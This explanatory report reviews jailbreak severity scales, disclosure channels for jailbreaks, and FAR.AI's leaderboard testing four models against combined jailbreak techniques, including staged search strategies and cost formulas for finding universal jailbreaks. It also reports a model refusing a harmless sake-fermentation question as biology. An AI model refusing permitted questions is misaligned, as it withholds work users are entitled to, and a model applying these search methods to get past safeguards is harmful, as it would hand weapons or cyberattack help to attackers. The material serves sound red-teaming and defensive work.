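Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging program Log4j. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines one jailbroken model that finds the flaw in that month, when by assumption no other tool can, and another that finds it today. Wiz's *GHSA-mf4f-j588-5xm8*, an entry in a vulnerability database, gives the flaw's score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 0-to-10 scale for software flaws.

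| | December 2021 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Other tools that can find the flaw | None (assumed) | Every scanner |
| Capability gain from the jailbreak | Large | Zero |
| Severity of the jailbreak | Severe | CJS-0 |
| CVSS score of the flaw | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The model does the same thing in both cases, and only the tools available to everyone else have changed. The two scales now give different scores because they measure different things. The flaw still scores 10.0 because a company running an old version of Log4j is in as much danger as it was in 2021. The jailbreak scores zero because an attacker no longer needs a jailbroken model to find that company's server.

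A CJS rating therefore needs a date. Some jailbreaks on a developer's list will become less severe without being fixed, as scanners and other models catch up. Others will become more severe because somebody publishes the technique. A developer who rates each report only on arrival will gradually come to prioritize jailbreaks in the wrong order.

The example also raises a problem with the baseline. Anthropic compares a jailbroken model with scanners, public attack tools and "comparable publicly deployed resources", which can include other companies' models. If one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, attackers gain less capability from jailbreaking any other company's model. This correctly measures what an attacker gains from any one model. But if a single jailbreak worked on four companies' models, each company could point to the other three and rate the gain from jailbreaking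 its own model as zero, and none would have a reason to fix it first. The baseline for a shared jailbreak should therefore exclude every model it affects.

A rating of zero for finding Log4Shell also applies to only one answer. Most current models were trained on text about the flaw and could simply recall it. But a jailbroken model that found it by working through the code might also find unknown flaws, and its rating should depend on those.

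### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system is modelled on CVSS and grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Capability gain is also Anthropic's first axis, and scope is close to Anthropic's breadth axis. Ease of deployment resembles Anthropic's ease of weaponization, and could also cover some of what Anthropic scores as discoverability. Under both systems, a jailbreak is serious if it gives attackers something new, works widely and takes little effort to use.

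The Forum's proposal may matter more for its backers than for its criteria. OpenAI and Meta are both members of the Forum, and Meta joined in 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page. Anthropic named neither company as a partner for its draft. A scale is more valuable when competing developers also use it, because a "high" rating then means roughly the same thing at each company.

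The members also have a channel in which to use it. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* page gives jailbreaks as an example. A common rating would help a company that receives a warning decide how urgently to test its own models. The company would have to score capability gain again for its own model, since a jailbreak that unlocks a great deal in one model may unlock very little in a less capable one.

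### How far the CVSS comparison holds

Security teams have used CVSS for nearly two decades to discuss software flaws with vendors and regulators. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need a similar scoring system because, like software flaws, they will never be eliminated, so organisations must decide which ones to deal with first. Its evidence includes a proof published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt.

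The proof rules out a perfect guarded model, but it doesn't establish how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that works or how useful the answer would be. A severity scale has to measure both. Software has a similar limit, since no general procedure can find every flaw in every program, but people still fix individual flaws.

The comparison between jailbreaks and software flaws is weaker for repair. A programmer can often find and change the faulty lines of code so that the same attack never works again. A classifier trained on a jailbreak learns to recognise examples of it, but may still miss some repetitions as well as variants. If a repaired classifier blocks each attempt with an independent chance of 99%, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Few programmers would call a flaw patched if the old attack still worked once in a hundred tries, although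 the 99 or so blocked attempts might alert the developer's monitoring.

The contrast is one of degree, since the first repair for Log4Shell was also incomplete. Wiz lists that version, 2.15.0, as affected. A company that runs a guarded model on its own servers also has an advantage over most software makers, because it can replace a classifier for all users at once. Most software makers rely on each customer to install a patch, and some customers never do. The company loses this advantage if it has released the model's parameters.

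Variants also make it harder to decide what a rating applies to. Suppose a developer blocks a published jailbreak and a tester gets through again with a small change. If the variant were rated as a separate technique, it would score low on discoverability because nobody has published it. But anyone who had read the original might think of the same change. It would be safer to rate the failure pattern they share, and to lower the rating only after new variants fail too. Anthropic's draft partly allows for this, since the lack of a quick fix is a reason to raise the level.

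CVSS also illustrates the risk of relying on severity alone. Resilient Cyber cites research that found that using CVSS severity to choose which flaws to fix was no better than choosing at random. One reason is that CVSS severity doesn't reflect whether attackers are using a flaw. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and using it can give the same protection as using CVSS for about an eighth of the effort. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies with a decision method based on more factors.

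Anthropic's last two axes help predict use, but unlike EPSS, which uses data, they rely on judgement. None of the four axes measures whether anyone is already using the jailbreak. This omission is surprising because a company that runs its own model can often find out by searching its stored conversations, whereas the maker of an ordinary program usually can't see what happens on its customers' computers.

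The scale also leaves out where the model is deployed. Resilient Cyber notes that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can act by itself on a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot, because the model could do damage directly. The model's developer often doesn't know how it is deployed, so the companies that deploy it would have to adjust the rating themselves. Resilient Cyber doubts that most of them will, since most never made the equivalent adjustment to CVSS scores.

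Resilient Cyber is also concerned that a scale maintained by the companies whose products it rates will have a credibility problem, and that moving the work from Anthropic to the Frontier Model Forum does little to solve it. It would prefer a body such as OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, which had begun its own AI Vulnerability Scoring System before Anthropic published its draft. That system covers many AI weaknesses besides jailbreaks and had reached version 0.8. Resilient Cyber's author discloses being a founding member of the project. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives in it, so choosing OWASP would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

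### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

A rating is useful only if the developer hears about the jailbreak. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) reviews the available ways to report jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a non-profit research organisation, and has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tested OpenAI's biological safeguards.

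| Route | Who can use it | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's CBRN bounties | People the company accepts | Paid; a non-disclosure agreement covers all findings |
| Anthropic's cyber programme on HackerOne | Anyone | Unpaid; no non-disclosure agreement; publication after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Google's feedback buttons and legal form | Any user | No way to describe the technique, and no promise of action |
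| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Anyone | Outside the company's bounty |

In July 2026, Anthropic opened the HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Participants may also report a jailbreak to other companies whose models it affects. This is important because many jailbreaks work on more than one model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the programme much more transparent than usual and want Anthropic to open a similar one for CBRN jailbreaks.

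Anthropic has argued that without legitimate, well-paid ways to report a jailbreak, a malicious researcher may sell it on the black market. By that reasoning, the programme's lack of payment is a drawback. The programme still serves people who want to publish their work or warn the company, but it offers no financial incentive to report a jailbreak instead of selling it to criminals.

### The critics and the developers' positions

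Barton-Cooper and Gleave's first complaint is that the routes for reporting jailbreaks are uneven across companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from whatever programmes they have for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given guidance on a chemical weapon. The only reply was automated. This is one person's experience with one company, but the report was about as serious as such a report can be, and it went to the address given in SpaceXAI's own rules.

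Google does not think disclosure programmes are the right solution for jailbreaks, because repairs require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's experience gives each side some support, since the company fixed some weaknesses with quick retraining and others only with a redesign. Even so, Google's argument concerns how long a repair takes, and a slow repair gives a company more reason to want an early report.

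The second complaint concerns confidentiality. OpenAI's terms are about as broad as those of Anthropic's CBRN bounty: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that secrecy protects the public until the company fixes the jailbreak. They object that the secrecy then continues indefinitely, and that the agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to warn a second company about a jailbreak that also works on its model. Some researchers refuse to sign and instead publish on social media, where attackers can read about the jailbreak before any developer has fixed it.

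Software researchers solved a similar problem with a time limit. They kept a flaw secret for a few months while the maker repaired it, telling other affected companies privately, and then published it. This works less well for jailbreaks, because a published technique can help people find variants that the repair missed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose keeping prompts and harmful answers secret but letting researchers describe their work in general terms after the repair or after a fixed period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers.

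They suspect that Anthropic's cyber programme is more open than its CBRN bounty because of outside pressure after the Fable 5 affair. The programme opened just after the model returned, which fits that explanation. Safety is also a reason to treat the two subjects differently, because defenders can use many findings about software flaws to protect their own systems, while detailed answers about biological weapons have far fewer protective uses. That could justify keeping the biological weapons answers secret permanently, but not the fact that a jailbreak existed.

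A third problem is that researchers who report jailbreaks may lack legal protection. Many companies promise not to take legal action against people who look for security flaws in good faith, which is known as a safe harbour. This promise may not cover jailbreak testing, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes. Testers have to ask for harmful answers, which breaks the developer's usage rules, so they may not report a jailbreak for fear of admitting that they broke the rules.

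Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest that developers may avoid acknowledging reports because a written record could help someone sue them. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of liability could discourage companies from documenting risks. They also point to OpenAI's support, later withdrawn, for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm. This shows that companies worry about liability, but it is weak evidence that any company has ignored a report for that reason, since a company with too few staff to handle reports would also fail to respond.

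Their last complaint is that developers grade the severity of reports themselves, often against criteria that the researcher can't see. A company that boasts of withstanding outside attacks has a reason to call a successful one minor. Gleave's organisation has good contacts at the leading companies. In its experience, they listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables for repairs and promise no particular action. The companies may be right in these disputes, since researchers also benefit when others consider their discoveries important.

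Anthropic has partly answered this criticism by publishing the CJS scale and asking for comments on it, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave support. Outsiders can now dispute a cyber rating axis by axis. But Anthropic still rates jailbreaks of its own models, and the scale does not cover CBRN jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent expert to hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include each such case in published statistics.

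They also ask for programmes that stay open all year, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology bounties already did by then.

### An independent clearing house

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to take over most of this work. A researcher would report a jailbreak once. The organisation would check the researcher's identity, grade the report on a common scale, and notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited period for repairs, it would help the researcher publish and pay a reward from a fund financed by the developers. It would also publish how many jailbreaks were reported for each model, how severe they were and how long the repairs took.

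The model for this is the CERT Coordination Center, which has passed reports of software flaws between researchers and companies since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's existing process. The tool still depends on developers choosing to respond.

An independent grader would remove the most obvious conflict of interest and could treat a jailbreak that affects four companies as one problem. But it would hold working jailbreaks, some of them not yet fixed, for many models, which would make it an attractive target for thieves. It would also need specialists in biology, chemistry and computer security to judge the answers, and many of these specialists already work for the developers or for firms that test models for them.

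## One test for four companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and the government institutes each used their own questions, thresholds and rules, so nobody could tell from their results which company's models were hardest to jailbreak. In July 2026 FAR.AI published the AI Security Leaderboard, which ran the same attacks on four models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) reports hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini and none for Claude or GPT.

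### The 360 goals

The researchers wrote 360 harmful goals, each describing something an attacker might want from the model. There are 72 goals in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks.

Half of the goals are technical questions that ask for inherently dangerous information without mentioning a harmful purpose. The other half state a harmful purpose. A jailbreaking method that works on only one kind can't reach the leaderboard's threshold of 54 out of the 72 goals in a domain.

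The researchers jailbroke an open-weight model and used it to write first drafts of the goals. Two outside experts then reviewed each goal in the technical half, checking that it was feasible, that it had little legitimate use, and that rewording could not make it innocent. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous knowledge overlaps more with ordinary industrial work. As a further check, the researchers asked the four models whether each goal was harmful. In 1,439 of 1,440 cases, the model either answered yes or refused to answer.

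The researchers also sent each goal ten times with no jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 180 technical goals, seven of them radiological or nuclear. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so for one, and Fable 5 for none. No model helped with any goal that stated a harmful purpose.

But once a jailbreak was in use, the openly harmful goals were barely harder to get answered than the technical ones, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Adam Gleave of FAR.AI. Gleave suggested that developers may not bother to defend against stated intent because an attacker can leave it out. But he thought they were missing an easy improvement, since people find it harder to hide their purpose over a long project than in one question.

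### Random and expert-guided attacks

FAR.AI built its attacks from a pool of mostly public jailbreak techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random to estimate how common working attacks are in the pool. An experienced red teamer put together another 500 to show what someone with good judgement would find there. Every attack was fixed in advance, so none changed in response to a model's replies.

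Running 1,500 attacks on 360 goals against four models would take 2.16 million attempts. To save money, the researchers tested in stages and dropped weak attacks early. They judged each attack separately for each model and domain.

| Stage | Goals per domain | Successes needed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 others | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54, which makes the attack a universal jailbreak |

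The first stage takes 240,000 attempts, about a ninth of the full number. It rejects few good attacks, because one that works 75% of the time has less than a 3% chance of failing on more than four of eight goals. An attack that works half the time will often pass the first stage but has almost no chance of passing the last.

FAR.AI's threshold for "universal" is lower than Anthropic's. An attack with an independent 75% chance of success on each question would succeed on all eight questions in Anthropic's bounty only about 10% of the time. FAR.AI's count of universal jailbreaks therefore can't be compared with Anthropic's.

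### Checking the graders

A language model checked whether each answer complied, addressed the attacker's goal, and contained at least half of the harmful content listed in a rubric. An answer had to pass all three checks. The rubrics follow the method from Anthropic's first bounty, but the researchers gave no credit for harmless facts, so a safe, general answer would get none.

Members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 answers by hand, and the grader agreed with them on 86%. The researchers reviewed the 84 disagreements again without seeing either verdict, which raised agreement to 89.0%. Because they rechecked only the disagreements, the figure could only rise, so the true agreement may be somewhat lower.

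After this review, the grader had wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. These errors make the models look safer than they are. The grader had marked 206 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older Grok 4.3 as failures, but people judged 58 of them (28%) to be real jailbreaks. If the same proportions held in the main test, an attack that the grader scored at 70% would have worked on about 76% of the goals, enough to count as universal.

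The grader did worst in biology, where 20 of the 40 answers it had marked as failures were real jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack scored at 50% would actually have reached the 75% threshold. Forty answers is a small sample, and the people who labelled them were not biologists. Still, the lack of a universal jailbreak on the leaderboard is weaker evidence in biology than in other domains.

Grading errors are unlikely to explain the good results for Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers also checked 200 answers from two earlier models from those companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no real jailbreaks.

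### Results for the four models

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Each attack in the table worked in at least one domain. The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreaks in either.

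The counts understate the effect of expert guidance because the expert sample was half the size of the random one. The attacks the expert chose succeeded about 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini, and they were more likely to work in several domains. The expert had not tailored them to any model, so someone who focused on Gemini alone would probably have done even better.

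The gap between the two weaker models also depends on the attacker. Random attacks succeeded 3.5 times as often on Grok as on Gemini, but expert-guided attacks succeeded only 1.7 times as often. Gemini's safeguards therefore have a much larger advantage over Grok's against someone who chooses attacks at random than against someone who knows what tends to work.

### From a success rate to a cost

FAR.AI's headline measure is the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random sampling. The researchers divided the money they spent on a model by the number of jailbreaks they found, which is the same as

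average cost = cost of trying one attack ÷ share of attacks that are universal jailbreaks

The published averages imply that FAR.AI spent about $3,650 on the random attacks against Grok and $5,000 on those against Gemini.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of trying one attack | $3.65 | $5.00 |
| Share that are universal jailbreaks | 6.3% | 1.8% |
| Attacks tried for each success | about 16 | about 56 |
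| Average cost | $58 | $278 |

Someone who spent exactly $58 on Grok would succeed about 65% of the time, and would need around $170 for a 95% chance.

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates the result when it describes $58 as enough for an attack that got harmful information in every domain tested. The $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

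The formula doesn't work for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because no attacks succeeded and it would require dividing by zero. The rule of three handles this case. If *p* is the true share of working attacks, the chance that 1,000 random attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 1,000. After 1,000 failures, one can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the attacks in the pool work. For *n* failures, the limit is 3/*n*.

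At $5 per attack, a success rate of 0.3% would mean an average cost of about $1,700 per successful attack, so the true average is probably at least that high. It could be far higher, and it is infinite if no attack in the pool works.

A limit of 0.3% would still allow 300,000 universal jailbreaks in a pool of 100 million combinations. The 500 failed expert-guided attempts are more reassuring, because the same choices worked so often on the other two models. But both results cover only attacks from this pool and put no limit on how well a different kind of attack would do.

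### The corrected cost estimate

The simple average has some faults as a measure of what an attacker would pay. FAR.AI went on looking after its first success, whereas an attacker can stop. The average also treats 20 slight variations on one idea as 20 separate discoveries. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate the cost for an attacker who tests one attack at a time, spends little on those that look weak, and stops at the first universal jailbreak:

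cost = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*N* ÷ *W*) × *R*

Here *c* is the average price of one query. The attacker first tries each attack on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. A share *s* of the attacks survives, and each survivor gets further tests, up to 103 in all. The researchers chose 103 because that many tests can distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. The attacker would wrongly accept the weaker attack about 5% of the time and correctly accept the stronger one about 80% of the time.

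*N* is the number of attacks in the sample, and *W* is the number expected to pass both steps, with less weight for those that only just reach the threshold. *N* ÷ *W* is therefore how many attacks the attacker has to try to find one that passes. If none of them works, *W* is close to zero and *N* ÷ *W* has no upper limit. In that case, the researchers set *W* to 3, using the rule of three again.

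In an invented example, each query costs five cents, and of 1,000 sampled attacks, 10% survive the first step and 20 would pass both. The attacker makes 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 queries per attack on average and tries an average of 50 attacks to find one that passes both, which costs about $44. If the attacker made all 103 queries for every attack, the search would cost about $258. The saving is large because most attacks fail the first step and need only 8 queries.

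The last factor, *R*, corrects for similarity between attacks. The researchers measure the similarity of two attacks as the number of techniques they share divided by the number of different techniques used in either, ignoring techniques that every attack uses. They then calculate the effective number of different successes in the sample. Ten equally good jailbreaks with nothing in common count as ten, and *R* is 1. If every pair has a similarity of one half, the ten count as about 1.8, so *R* is 5.5 and the estimated cost is 5.5 times as high.

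This correction is open to question, because an attacker who draws at random from FAR.AI's own pool will find a working attack just as quickly whether or not the working ones resemble each other. It makes more sense for an attacker with a different pool, which might lack the one idea that works. It is also useful to a developer, who may be able to fix ten variations on one idea with a single repair.

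| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 |
| Cyberattacks | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 |

An attacker who skipped the first step would pay about five to eleven times as much for the same jailbreaks. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, with Grok the cheapest to jailbreak, then Gemini, then the other two.

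The order of the domains is less stable. By the simple average, cyberattacks were Grok's cheapest domain at $24, but by the corrected estimate they were the most expensive of the four domains in which FAR.AI found a jailbreak. Many of Grok's cyber jailbreaks may have been close variations or barely good enough. Neither measure alone is enough to conclude that one domain is better protected than another.

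The $14,200 figure is the same for every model where FAR.AI found nothing, so it can't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to jailbreak. It is also a lower bound on the average cost, but a lucky attacker could pay less.

These figures cover only the cost of querying the model, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, including a way to grade the answers. They leave out the attacker's time and the trouble of replacing banned accounts. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that bans are a weak defence at present because resellers sell new accounts cheaply, and he suggested requiring a minimum deposit for each account.

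### The domains where safeguards failed

For the two weak models, Timm and colleagues ranked the ten combinations of model and domain by how often random attacks succeeded, and again by how often expert-guided attacks did. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean they were identical. The expert mostly did better where random attacks already worked, and did not uncover new kinds of weakness.

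Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since both samples came from the same pool of techniques and Grok was weaker than Gemini overall. But the result is useful to a developer with a small budget, because a cheap random test can show which domains its experts should look at first.

Biology was the best protected domain on both models. A likely reason appears in the researchers' test without jailbreaks, which recorded how often each company's service blocked a request before the model wrote anything. The table averages results across the two kinds of goal.

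| Domain | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
| Cyberattacks | 100% | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| Chemical | 100% | 1% | 1% | 39% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0% | 6% |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

Google and SpaceXAI evidently had a working filter for biology but had not extended it to most other subjects. Gleave thinks that companies began with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and that safeguards take about a year to get ready for use. He also thinks biology is easier to divide into safe and dangerous questions. In chemistry, public treaties name the weapons, and the sensitive part is manufacturing, which has many ordinary uses.

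Other defenses matter besides early blocking, however. GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked almost no chemical requests at this stage, yet FAR.AI found no universal chemical jailbreak, so the model's own refusals or later checks must have stopped the attacks. Grok's service blocked 39% of plain chemical requests, but chemistry was still its cheapest domain in the corrected estimate.

Fable 5's perfect record in this table also has a drawback that the leaderboard does not measure, because FAR.AI sent only harmful requests. A model that refused everything would have come first. Gleave said that when he asked Fable 5 a harmless question about how sake is fermented, it treated the question as biology and passed him to a weaker model.

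### Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5

FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 with the same attacks two weeks before Grok 4.5. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the number of universal jailbreaks was similar or higher on Grok 4.5, and random attacks found more on it overall.

This is consistent with SpaceXAI having improved only a biology filter. A general improvement in the model's refusals would probably have helped in the other domains too. The grader had a high miss rate in biology, so the new model's true number may be above zero. But the same grader scored both models, so the fall from ten is probably real.

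Grok 4.5 looked clearly better on biology alone but worse on the total from random attacks. A company's report of progress in the area it worked on may therefore be accurate even though most of the risk is unchanged.

### Recommended defences

Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence. Developers should monitor the model's private reasoning, where a plan to comply may appear before the answer does, and its internal activations, as Anthropic's probes do. They should filter requests and answers separately, with filters that take the earlier conversation into account, and train the model to prioritise its developer's instructions over a user's. They should also test combinations of known attacks, because defences that stop each attack alone may fail when an attacker combines them.

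Gleave's first choice would be a monitor that reads the whole transcript, with the model required to reason before answering. In his experience, even a jailbroken model usually writes openly in its reasoning about the harm it is about to do. His second choice is to train the model to reason about whether it should refuse. He is more cautious about activation probes, which take little compute but depend on the same internal activations as the model's own refusals, so one attack may defeat both.

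The evidence for these defences is that Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with the best results, have spent more than a year building layered safeguards. That fits the recommendation, but the two companies differ from the others in other ways, and FAR.AI did not switch the defences on and off to measure what each one adds. FAR.AI had also attacked OpenAI's safeguards in 2025, and repairs made after those tests may have helped OpenAI's newer models resist similar attacks.

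### The Minimal Standard

The leaderboard comes with a written requirement, the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which developers should deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that nobody can reliably get practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks by using a known or easily found attack of the kinds FAR.AI tested. FAR.AI says that several companies already use defences good enough to meet the standard and have described them publicly.

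One reliable jailbreak is enough to prove that a model fails this standard, but no test can prove that a model passes, because the standard covers every easily found attack and a test can try only a sample. FAR.AI acknowledges this and calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". It suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use the results to decide which models to examine more closely.

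A fixed standard also encourages developers to prepare for the test. A company could train its classifiers on FAR.AI's published categories of attack and improve its score without making its models much harder to jailbreak in other ways. FAR.AI has withheld some attacks and plans to revise the standard as attacks and defences change, which should help.

The case for a shared minimum is that attackers can choose which model to use. Someone whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok, so getting help from one of the four models is about as hard as getting it from the weakest. How much this matters depends on what the weakest model can do once jailbroken, which FAR.AI did not measure, and on what other models are available. Gleave said that FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model. If Google and SpaceXAI met the standard, some attackers would move to open-weight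 models.

### Disclosure and the companies' replies

FAR.AI sent the four companies an unredacted report before publication so they could correct errors and begin repairs. The public version leaves out details that would help an attacker. Governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can ask for the unredacted version.

Companies sometimes disagree about how serious a reported finding is. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that one developer had answered a finding he considered severe with "Sorry, that's not on our roadmap", while another had given the same kind of output its highest priority. Publishing a comparison puts some pressure on the first developer that a private report does not.

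Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. This criticism is partly fair, because FAR.AI checked that answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were accurate or how much uplift they would give. On Anthropic's severity scale, a jailbreak that added nothing to existing tools would rate zero, however reliable it was.

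Timm and colleagues answer that newer models lose little ability when jailbroken, and that differences in quality cannot explain a gap as large as the one between hundreds of jailbreaks and none. Their answer is a convincing defence of the ranking, but it does not establish how dangerous any of the 231 expert-guided jailbreaks of Gemini was.

### Adaptive attacks and later comparisons

The largest gap in the test is adaptive attacks, which FAR.AI left out because running them on so many goals would have cost too much. Such attacks are the most likely to succeed against strong safeguards, and UK AISI's automated method had already beaten classifiers from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Gleave estimates that a determined expert could jailbreak either company's models, but would need weeks to do it.

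Other testers have also had some success with all four companies' chatbots. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office ran four covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and that each chatbot first refused and later helped.

FAR.AI plans to test new models as they come out and to add a section for open-weight ones. Other organisations have published comparisons of newer models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attack, which may span several turns, gets past a model's safeguards. In November 2026 the chance for chemical weapons was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so Google's model was still behind OpenAI's on this measure. Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards were no stronger against biological weapons (6.2%) than against chemical ones, unlike those of Gemini 3.1 Pro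 in FAR.AI's tests.

Grok's position varies more. *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, from the security company F5 Labs, ranks the later Grok 4.7 third. SpaceXAI may have improved its safeguards since July, or the index may measure something else.

A newer index covers the harmless requests that FAR.AI left out. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a score that combines how reliably a model refuses harmful requests, including under common attacks, with how often it answers harmless ones. A developer can't get a top score on it by blocking every question about biology.
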